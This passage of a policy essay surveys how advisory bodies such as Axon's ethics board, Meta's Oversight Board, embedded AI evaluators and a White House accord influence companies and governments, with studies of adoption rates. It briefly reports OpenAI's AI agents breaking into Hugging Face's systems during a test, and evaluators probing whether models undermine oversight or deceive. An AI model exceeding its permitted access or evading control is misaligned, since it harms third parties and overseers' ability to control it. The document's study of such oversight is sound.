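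The duty to reply can also produce empty answers. A department can meet its deadline by promising to study a problem, then send a similar letter the next year. The transport board counters this by grading the answers and keeping a recommendation open until something happens, which takes permanent staff and years of attention. A commission that dissolves after reporting has nobody to do this work. The duty also has no effect unless someone can send a formal recommendation. The Energy Department was still required by statute to answer the nuclear safety board when the board was down to one member.

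## Advisory bodies appointed by companies

A company that appoints a panel to advise on its own products usually sets the panel's rules. It chooses and pays the members, decides what to ask them, owns the evidence they need, and can close the panel when it likes. The Federal Advisory Committee Act's rules on open meetings and minutes do not normally apply. The company has to reply publicly to the panel only if it has promised to, whereas federal law requires the Energy Department to answer its nuclear safety board.

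Advisers to companies have some advantages over advisers to security agencies. If they resign, they can usually explain why without revealing state secrets, although they may have signed confidentiality agreements. Companies also need customers, investors and skilled employees, any of whom may take the advisers' side.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon, formerly Taser International, sells stun guns and body cameras to police forces. In 2018 it set up an AI ethics board of outside experts on technology, policing and privacy. In its first report, in June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras, partly because it made more mistakes with women and people of colour. Axon agreed the same day not to sell the feature for the time being.

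Axon clearly adopted the advice, but it gave up little by doing so. The company had no such product on sale, and San Francisco had banned its police from using face recognition a month earlier. The promise was also temporary. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compared faces with a watch list of several thousand people.

In 2022 Axon asked the board about a narrow trial with police of a drone carrying a Taser. The board voted 8–4 against it, according to the members' later statement, quoted by AI News. A few weeks later, on 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced a much bigger plan to place armed drones in schools and other likely targets and surround them with cameras. According to Fortune (2022), chief executive Rick Smith argued that the only workable response to a mass shooter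 was another person with a gun and that the country needed something better.

Barry Friedman, the law professor who chaired the board, said he had "begged" Smith not to go public without consulting it, as its operating principles required (The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023)). The members had no way to enforce this requirement. Nine of the 12 resigned on 6 June. In a joint letter that The Markup quotes, they wrote that they had always understood they were only advisers and had seen Axon reject their advice before. This time they objected to the company rushing ahead while the board was urging caution. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had joined believing they could influence Axon, and had done so for a time.

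Before the resignations, Smith told the Associated Press that he wanted the idea to be part of the public debate about school safety (AP's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). That is a fair reason to publish it, but he could have included the board's objections. Axon paused the project as the members left. The resignations and bad publicity seem to have brought about the pause after the 8–4 vote had failed to do so, but members who resign can't apply that pressure again. In 2023 Axon bought a company that makes drones for the military.

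### Google's council

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council of eight people. It was to meet four times that year to discuss subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members included William Burns, a former deputy secretary of state, and Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

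More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Others objected to a member who ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google said the council could not work as intended in the current environment and dissolved it. The council had never met and gave no advice.

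Google had some reason to invite a conservative, because a council that only its own employees liked might have had little credibility elsewhere. The employees replied that someone who opposed legal protections for transgender people should not advise on whether AI treats people fairly. A minister can defend a disputed choice of advisers by citing a statute, a selection panel or an electoral mandate. Google had no similar defence because it had picked the members on its own authority, but it could end the argument at once by dissolving the council. Its staff had more influence than the advisers, and their protests the year before had also led Google to give up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage.

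### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has given up more control than the other companies. In 2019 it put $130 million into a trust to pay for an Oversight Board, and it added $150 million in 2022. Meta chose the board's first co-chairs, and then the other early members jointly with them. The trustees formally appoint members and can remove them for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they decide a case.

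Meta's Oversight Board began taking cases in October 2020. Users can appeal to the board over Meta's decisions to delete a post or leave one up, and Meta can also refer cases. When the board rules on a post, Meta must comply unless doing so would break the law. The board's recommendations about Meta's general policies are not binding, but Meta has promised to respond to them publicly within 60 days. The binding rulings cover very little of what Meta does, because the board hears only a few dozen cases a year out of hundreds of thousands of appeals.

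A ruling on one case can still affect policy. Facebook suspended Donald Trump indefinitely in January 2021, after his supporters attacked the Capitol. In May the Oversight Board upheld the suspension but found that Facebook's rules did not provide for indefinite suspensions, and gave the company six months to choose a proper penalty. Facebook set the suspension at two years and published rules for suspending public figures during unrest.

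The case also showed that the board depended on Facebook for information about the company's systems, even though it had secure funding and could bind the company on individual posts. The board had asked about cross-check, a system that gave well-known users extra review before Facebook removed their posts. Facebook said it used the system for a small number of decisions. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from documents leaked by a former employee, that cross-check had covered 5.8 million users in 2020. The board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming.

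At the end of 2025 the board said that Meta had implemented about three-quarters of its more than 300 recommendations. Some recommendations were as modest as translating the rules into another language, but the figure counts them the same as changes to what users may say. It also leaves out decisions on which Meta never asked for advice. Meta could obey every ruling and answer every recommendation on time and still make major policy changes without consulting the board. In 2022 it asked the board whether to relax its rules on COVID-19 misinformation, and waited for the answer. In January 2025 it made its largest policy change in years, ending its American fact-checking programme and loosening its rules on hateful speech, without first asking for a similar opinion. The board said three months later that Meta had announced the changes hastily and had not shown whether it had studied their effect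 on human rights.

### OpenAI's council on well-being

OpenAI introduced a council of outside researchers on technology and mental health on 14 October 2025. The members' role, according to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), was to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI. Hours later Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. He had not told his staff beforehand, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.

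The council unanimously opposed the plan. One member warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". Families had already sued the company over suicides that followed long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI planned to keep children out with software that estimates a user's age, but it misclassified minors as adults in about 12 per cent of cases. The Decoder puts the number of under-age weekly users at about 100 million, so around 12 million might have got through.

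Altman argued that OpenAI should "treat adult users like adults" (quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*). Whether adults should be able to have sexual conversations with a chatbot is a question of values, and a panel of psychologists has no special authority over it. But the error rate for minors is a factual matter, and a company that accepts Altman's principle still has to tell who is an adult.

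OpenAI had planned to launch the feature in the first quarter of 2026, but in early March it postponed the launch indefinitely. It said that it wanted to concentrate on other products, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also played a part. It added that the feature was still coming, The Decoder reports. The council may have strengthened the internal concerns, or OpenAI may have delayed because its age checks did not work. The company had not promised to publish the council's advice, and the public learned of the council's unanimous opposition from a newspaper.

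### Safety advisers on the company's own staff

Companies usually leave decisions about whether a new AI model is safe to release to employees instead of outside councils. OpenAI's leaders appoint senior staff to a Safety Advisory Group. Under the April 2025 version of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling severe risks, the group reviews test results and recommends what safeguards a model needs. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, can accept or reject the recommendation. The board's safety committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

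Members of such a group understand the technology and can see far more than any outside council, but they work for the person who may overrule them and have no right to publish a disagreement. OpenAI at least says in writing who decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic had the highest at 34 per cent. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. The scores measure written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Stelling and colleagues also accept that low scores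 may be natural in such a young field.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, outside testers mostly examined an AI model shortly before its release. During a cybersecurity test in July of that year, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checks on a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo argued that outsiders would need to work inside the company and see what its employees see.

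On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, promised to let independent evaluators do this. Altman quickly endorsed the idea and spoke of "employee-like access". Ten days later OpenAI published the principles it wanted outside assessors to follow, including that the company should have time to fix problems before assessors published them (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

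Anthropic began by giving access to METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may criticise in public without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

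Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. Its first named evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's money, but it has a reason to stay on good terms with a business partner. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate an AI company with which they have other significant business.

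OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, with four organisations.

- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, and plans a separate test of the company's monitoring.
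- Transluce, another research group, will spend six weeks checking how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).
- Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and correct training. They are the main audience for its findings, though it will also publish some (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

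The terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet existed for this kind of work, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

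OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Under another rule, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule keeps rumours out of safety reports, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of an awkward fact that only employees know. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

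Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. Korbak had been the company's technical contact for two evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so other employees might well conclude that talking to evaluators is risky.

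Time also limits the evaluators. The three researchers who investigated that attack had six days on site in total, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. A team of six with four months should do better, though the company produces new evidence every day.

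### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed a one-page agreement with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and with Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. Each company agreed to four layers of control, set out in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026):

1. internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking other systems
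2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditors

The Accord is voluntary. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it does not create a government-appointed auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and negotiate what the auditor examines. The signatories will meet to agree on standards, which may cause legal trouble. Crowell & Moring points out that plaintiffs have already brought antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating to slow development.

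Under the commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), auditors send their reports to a committee of the company's own directors, and the company does not have to publish anything. Directors have legal duties to the company, and an independent committee might take a warning more seriously than executives would. But the public would learn of the warning only if the company released it or had separately given the auditor a right to publish.

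For two months the Accord had no public deadlines. On 3 December the companies met members of the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of the dates:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls |
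| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

A signatory that misses a date faces no penalty under the Accord, though investors or regulators might accuse it of misleading them. The Accord suggests that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the advisers | Who may publish | Who may end it |
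|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leaders | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR, subject to redactions it can criticise | No law requires Anthropic to continue |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Apollo, subject to redactions and the rule on staff conversations | Ends after four months unless OpenAI agrees to more |
| Auditors under the Accord | Each company | Whatever the company and auditor agree | Each company may withdraw |

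### The companies' case for control

Companies argue that they must keep control because the technology changes quickly, much of the evidence has to stay secret, and they understand their own systems best.

Speed is a good argument for letting companies set up their own advisory arrangements. METR had desks at Anthropic about a month after Amodei's promise, whereas Congress took decades to require automatic braking on trains. Speed is a weaker reason for ignoring advisers once they are in place. Axon rushed out its drone plan and paused it within days. Altman announced plans for erotica before asking OpenAI's new council, and five months later the company had postponed them indefinitely. Neither company got its product to customers sooner by skipping the consultation. An advisory body can also work quickly if its rules allow. Meta's board has decided some urgent cases within two weeks under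 an expedited procedure.

Confidentiality matters more for frontier AI than it did in the four earlier cases. Anthropic argues that some details of its safety work would help malicious people and that others, such as how much computing power it uses, are commercially sensitive. Nobody needed such secrets to judge whether schools should have armed drones or whether an age check that fails for one minor in eight is good enough. Axon's advisers did keep their 8–4 vote private until the company had announced its plan, and secrecy at Meta kept even the board from learning how large cross-check was.

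Anthropic defends its answer to this problem by comparing METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). METR has more freedom in one respect, because it can publish its findings, while bank examiners' findings are normally confidential. But a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot ask them to leave.

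The companies' claim to superior expertise is stronger for the technology than for its effects. Axon knew how to build a drone, but its board knew more about how police use new weapons. OpenAI had measured the errors in its own age check, but the council's members had spent their careers studying how technology affects mental health. Executives at both companies made their announcements without waiting for advice from the experts they had recruited, and Google's executives never had the chance to hear from their advisers.

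## How often recommendations are adopted, and under what conditions

An advisory body can have a high adoption rate but little say over the biggest decisions, as Meta's Oversight Board does. Individual cases can make advisers seem less influential than they are, because people remember dramatic refusals such as Truman's or Nixon's and forget routine acceptances. Several researchers have tried to avoid this by counting every recommendation or vote of a certain kind. The adoption rates they found range from under a third to almost nine in ten, and much of the variation comes from what they chose to count.

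### National security commissions

In *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2011), the political scientist Jordan Tama studied all 51 American commissions that reported on national security between 1981 and 2006. He included only temporary, purely advisory panels with at least one private citizen as a member, so his results do not cover standing committees.

*Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews of Tama's book, describes his two measures of a commission's impact. The first was whether the government adopted its main proposals, wholly or partly, within two years. For the second, he drew on 209 interviews with commission members, their staff and government officials, asking people to rate impact from one (none) to five (very large). The median score was 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women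 in the armed forces lowest, at 1.33.

In *A Theory of Commission Influence* (2011), Tama argues that Congress and the President usually need a special push to reform anything, and that commissions can supply it because of their political credibility. He expected a commission to have more impact if it followed a crisis, because leaders then want a plan quickly. He also expected more impact from commissions created by the executive branch, which can appoint a panel faster than Congress can and tends to choose members who disagree less, and from commissions with narrow mandates, which have fewer interests to satisfy. He tested these ideas against the rival view that commissions have more impact when they have more expertise.

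The reviewers report that the statistical tests largely supported Tama's argument, and that a crisis was especially important. *Recipe for Success* (2025), a memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, cites his figures. Commissions that followed a crisis had about half of their recommendations implemented, while those that did not had around 31 per cent fully adopted. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because one is for recommendations "implemented" and the other for recommendations "fully adopted".

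Tama found that political credibility mattered more than technical expertise. This is plausible for commissions that propose reorganisations and new budgets, because officials who want such changes usually need votes more than information. It may not hold for a panel that has to establish a test's error rate.

The impact scores are fairly rough. Between two and 20 people rated each commission, with a median of six, and some of them were rating their own work. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, pointed to a commission on terrorism that scored 3.08 although the government adopted none of its main proposals in the next 18 months. The Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence scored only 2.78, but Johnson thought it had prompted many quiet improvements inside the agencies. He had worked for that commission, so he was not a neutral judge. Tama replied that the officials he interviewed would have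 known about such changes and taken them into account.

The 9/11 Commission met only one of Tama's three conditions, because Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to rethink American cybersecurity, met none of them. Yet according to FDD, the government had wholly or partly implemented 58 per cent of its 82 original recommendations within two years. Four of its members sat in Congress, its staff turned 54 of the recommendations into draft legislation, and few politicians had fixed views on the subject. The later scores come from the commission's successor project, housed at FDD, so they are not independent.

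A commission's effect is also hard to separate from that of the crisis. After a terrorist attack, a government will change something whatever a commission advises, but Tama claims that the commission can determine what changes. For example, the Hart-Rudman Commission proposed a homeland security agency in early 2001 and got little attention. Senator Joseph Lieberman took up the proposal after the attacks that September, and Congress created the Department of Homeland Security the following year. Without the attacks, Congress might not have acted on the commission's plan.

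A two-year limit can also miss a commission's later influence. President George W. Bush rejected most of the Iraq Study Group's main proposals, but senior officials from Barack Obama's presidential campaign told Tama that they had based Obama's plan for ending the war on the group's report. Obama later carried out that plan.

### Votes on medicines

The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts whether to approve a new product, allow a new use for an existing one, or act on a safety problem. The members usually vote, and the agency can disregard the result. Researchers can therefore compare a clear recommendation with a clear decision, which is rarely possible with a commission's long report.

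*Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) examined 376 committee meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the committee's advice in 22 per cent of cases. In three-quarters of these disagreements it was more restrictive than its advisers, for example by declining to approve a drug they had supported. The FDA disagreed more often when committee members were divided, but neither media coverage nor members' conflicts of interest made a measurable difference.

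Brennan (2019) reports in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* that the FDA departed from its advisers' recommendations after 13 of 27 votes on safety measures, such as adding warnings or withdrawing a product. In 12 of those 13 cases, the committee wanted a step that the FDA did not take within a year. The FDA was therefore often stricter than its advisers about approving products but slower to restrict them afterwards. This may be because an agency finds it harder to act against a product it has already approved, but 27 votes are too few to show that.

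*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers advisory committee votes on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 262 of 298 votes, or 88 per cent. For new drugs, the researchers compared votes with FDA actions at two points in time, and theitemised match rate depended considerably on which point they used.

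| Votes on new drugs | One year after each vote | By 30 November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| FDA action matched the vote | 185 of 215 (86%) | 182 of 207 (88%) |
| Committee favoured approval, but the FDA had not approved | 22 | 5 |
| Committee opposed approval, but the FDA had approved | 8 | 20 |

The last column leaves out eight votes that a later vote on the same drug replaced. The overall rate hardly changed, but the FDA looked more cautious than its advisers after one year and more lenient by 2022. Both descriptions are accurate, because a company whose drug fails at first can gather more evidence and try again. The median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one.

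Some of the 20 approvals may therefore have rested on new trials that would have satisfied the committee, but the FDA usually approved such drugs without consulting the advisers again. The advisers had voted to delay approval of the cancer drugs selinexor and olaparib until trial results arrived, and the agency approved both before then.

Daval and colleagues offer several explanations for the high rate of agreement, and the rate alone isn't enough to tell which are right. The advisers may have persuaded the FDA, or they may have been good at predicting what it would do anyway. The agency may also have organised committees in ways that favoured the decision it wanted.

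The FDA also decides which questions its committees receive, so the 88 per cent covers only the questions it chose to ask. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in 2021. An earlier study cited by Daval and colleagues found that committees reviewed more than half of new drugs before approval in 2010 but only 6 per cent in 2021. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, interprets the decline as a sign that the agency is strategic about when it seeks outside advice. The cost of meetings and the pandemic may also have contributed.

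### British select committees and Norwegian commissions

House of Commons select committees are groups of MPs who examine the work of government departments. They take evidence from experts, though they are not expert bodies themselves, and make recommendations that ministers can reject. The government normally replies to each report in writing.

Meghan Benton and Meg Russell, of University College London's Constitution Unit, followed seven of these committees from 1997 to 2010. The government accepted about 40 per cent of their recommendations and implemented a similar share. It was more willing to make small changes, but about a third of the calls for significant change succeeded. MacGregor, McKeganey and colleagues, in *Essays on the governance of drug policy*, quote Benton and Russell's conclusion that the recommendations were "considerably influential", including those for substantive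 policy changes.

Benton and Russell separated large requests from small ones, which is more informative than giving a single overall rate. But expert panels may get a smaller share of their recommendations adopted than select committees, whose members sit in Parliament and can question ministers in public.

*The Political Dynamics of Expert Group Influence*, by Christensen and Hesstvedt, examines whether Norwegian governments follow commissions appointed by their opponents. If commissions are partisan tools, a left-wing government should use reports from commissions appointed by a right-wing government less than reports from its own side's commissions. If commissions provide neutral expertise, it should use both about equally, or even use its opponents' reports more. The study measures use by counting citations in white papers, the documents in which governments set out policy, over about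 50 years.

The conference abstract describes the test but gives no result. A result would be useful because ministers who accept a report from a commission they appointed may only be accepting advice they had arranged to receive. A later government led by an opposing party would have had no part in appointing the commission, so its agreement would be better evidence that the advice itself was persuasive.

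### An invented panel that wins 15 out of 20

Suppose a panel makes 20 recommendations after reviewing the invented port authority that scans travellers' faces. The central one is to delete the pictures of everyone the authority has no reason to suspect. Three others are fairly demanding, such as publishing error rates every month. The remaining 16 are minor and concern things like signs, staff training and better lighting.

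The authority adopts 15 of the 20 recommendations, 14 of them minor and one demanding, but it refuses to delete the pictures it keeps of every traveller. Its director can still truthfully tell legislators that the authority has adopted three-quarters of the panel's advice.

Now suppose that the authority had already planned six of the 15 changes and watered down four of them, and that it had completed only eight after a year. Suppose also that the panel left out three further requests because the director had made clear that he would refuse them. A researcher could report any of these rates:

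| Method of counting | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| Treat all 20 recommendations equally | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Leave out the six changes already planned | 9 of 14 (64%) |
| Exclude the four changes that the authority watered down | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Stop counting after one year | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Add the three requests that the panel dropped | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Give the central recommendation ten times the weight of each other one | 15 of 29 (52%) |

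The authority behaved the same way in every row. Somebody has to choose the weights if the recommendations are weighted, so weighting may be less fair than it seems. For example, the panel might give the pictures a weight of 50, and the authority might object that better lamps did more for travellers.

### Why the published rates cannot be ranked

Published adoption rates are hard to interpret because some advisers ask for less when they expect a refusal. When British parliamentary committees review how past laws have worked, their weaker recommendations are accepted more often than stronger ones, and the committees seem to write weaker ones partly for that reason. A director of the Solarium Commission said that "every recommendation was created with political compromise in mind". This is sensible if the aim is to pass laws, but it means the commission's adoption rate partly measures how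 well it guessed what Congress would accept.

Most counts also give minor recommendations the same weight as major ones. The National Transportation Safety Board's acceptance rate of about 82 per cent covers recommendations ranging from inspecting a part to installing a new braking system. FDA votes have less of this problem because the central question usually gets its own vote. But Audrey Zhang told Brennan that reducing each meeting to one yes-or-no vote leaves out the hesitations members expressed when voting.

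Follow-up periods also differ. Zhang and colleagues stopped after one year and Tama after two, while Daval and colleagues followed some drugs for more than a decade. The adoption rate for the Solarium Commission's recommendations was 22 per cent after less than a year, 58 per cent after two years (counting partial implementation), and about three-quarters after five.

Comparisons within a single study are safer than comparisons between studies, because the same researchers applied the same rules to every case. Rates of 88 and 31 per cent therefore do not show that the FDA's advisers are almost three times as persuasive as a commission without a crisis. The finding that British governments accepted small changes more readily than large ones is more informative than the finding that their overall rate was about half the FDA's.

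### Conditions that favour adoption

More than one study links agreement among advisers to the adoption of their recommendations. The FDA departed from its committees more often when their votes were close, and Tama's reviewers list unanimity among the features of successful commissions. But Tama wrote in The Wilson Quarterly (2011) that more than two-thirds of the panels he studied had issued unanimous reports, so some panels with below-average scores must have been unanimous too. Agreement may also reflect clear evidence that would have persuaded the agency without a committee.

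Modest recommendations also seem more likely to be adopted. Benton and Russell found this directly, and Tama found something similar for narrow mandates, although a narrow mandate can still produce a drastic recommendation.

The evidence that a crisis matters comes mainly from Tama's data. *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (Tama, 2013) extended the data to January 2009 for a later article, but most of the commissions were the same, so the article was not an independent test. Some individual cases fit his finding. For example, Congress required automatic braking on trains within weeks of the Chatsworth crash, after decades of delay. Tama is the only source of evidence that executive commissions and those with narrow mandates do better, and the 9/11 and Solarium commissions show that neither condition is necessary. No other study reviewed here tests his finding that credibility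 matters more than expertise.

Similar evidence suggests that persistent lobbying helps get recommendations adopted. Members of the 9/11 Commission kept campaigning with private money after it closed, and the Solarium Commission's members and staff promoted its report at more than 80 events. Harold Brown, who led the Aspin-Brown Commission after Les Aspin, admitted to Tama that "we didn't make a big push". But commissions may lobby harder when they expect to succeed, so the lobbying may be partly a result of good prospects.

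Few of the bodies in these studies advised a controller that stood to lose much from their advice. The FDA has a reputation to protect, but it does not make or sell the drugs it judges. Select committees cover all kinds of departments, and many of their recommendations do not threaten anyone's power. None of the studies covered a company taking advice on its own products.

The closest match is a set of 12 major commissions and task forces that examined American intelligence and counterterrorism between 1991 and the attacks of September 2001. Amy Zegart, who studies US intelligence agencies, reviewed their recommendations. Most of the panels called for similar reorganisations, and the government did little in response, as Holsti and colleagues recount. Zegart counted recommendations that the government had implemented, which is a stricter standard than adoption. The agencies had reasons to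 resist, but most of the panels also worked without a major crisis to prompt action, so her study can't show which obstacle mattered more.

The September 11 attacks created a crisis, and the 9/11 Commission proposed a director of national intelligence with authority over all the intelligence agencies. The Defense Department complained that a strong civilian director might neglect military operations. Congress created the post in 2004 but without much of the power over budgets and staff that the commission had wanted. Tama includes partial adoption when counting successes, so this case can count as one.

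The proposal got as far as it did because people above the agencies wanted it. In the later article, *Crises, Commissions, and Reform*, Tama argues that presidents can use commissions to assert power over agencies, since the resulting reforms often centralise decisions. A president who wants more control over an intelligence agency can cite a bipartisan report. A company's advisers have no such ally unless a government or the company's directors or customers want the same change.

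## National advice on frontier AI in the United States and Britain

People who want to influence frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, have often advised governments because legislatures can force a company to change course, which its outside advisers cannot do. Two American advisory bodies have each had some of their proposals become law. The first wanted the government to use far more AI for national security. The second, in California, wanted AI companies to disclose more about their technology.

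### A commission that drafted its own bills

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence act of August 2018. The senior Republicans and Democrats on six congressional committees chose 12 of its 15 members, and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Other members included Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, and Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle.

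The commission sent Congress batches of recommendations while it was still working, whereas most commissions deliver one report and leave others to act on it. It timed the recommendations for the annual defence bill and supplied draft wording. Because Congress passes a defence bill every year, a proposal included in one does not have to pass on its own. The commission published its *Final Report*, of more than 700 pages, in March 2021 and closed that October. Schmidt then funded a private group, run by the commission's former executive director, to keep promoting its ideas.

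| The commission's advice | What happened |
|---|---|
| Put the Pentagon's AI centre directly under the department's leadership | Congress required this in the defence act for 2021 |
| Give researchers a national pool of computing power and data | Congress set up a task force to plan one, and the National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024 |
| Subsidise American chip manufacturing | Congress provided about $52 billion for the chip industry in 2022 |
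| Declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same promise from Russia and China | The United States did so in 2022, and China's president agreed to the principle in 2024 |
| Create a White House technology council under the vice president | No president created it |
| Found an academy to train digital specialists for government | Congress did not found it |
| Raise yearly spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion by 2026 | Congress came nowhere near this figure |

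The commission was one of several influences on Congress. Chip manufacturers had lobbied for the same subsidies, and a worldwide chip shortage in 2021 helped their case. The House science committee had its own AI bill, which also went into the defence act for 2021.

Most of the commission's advice also suited the Pentagon. The commission told the Pentagon to buy and use more AI, and it opposed a treaty that the Pentagon did not want either, one banning autonomous weapons. The commission's record shows how advisers can get a proposal into law, but it is weak evidence that they can restrain a security agency.

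At first, the commission met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued, and in June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to the commission. It then began to meet in public. The ruling mattered because executives whose companies sold computing to the government were advising it to buy more.

### California's working group

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models guard against catastrophic harm and hire outside auditors. He then asked three experts to advise on how the state should govern AI. They were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed the bill, so its supporters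 had some reason to worry about the choice.

The group worked from published research, historical cases and simulations, and it could not demand evidence from companies. It sent a draft to outside reviewers who disagreed strongly about AI risk, among them Yoshua Bengio, who fears that AI could escape human control, and Arvind Narayanan, who thinks such fears are exaggerated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) came out in its final version on 17 June 2025. It did not argue for or against any bill, and it offered eight principles under the motto "trust but verify". The main problem it identified was that companies revealed too little about their data, safety practices and tests for others to judge the risks.

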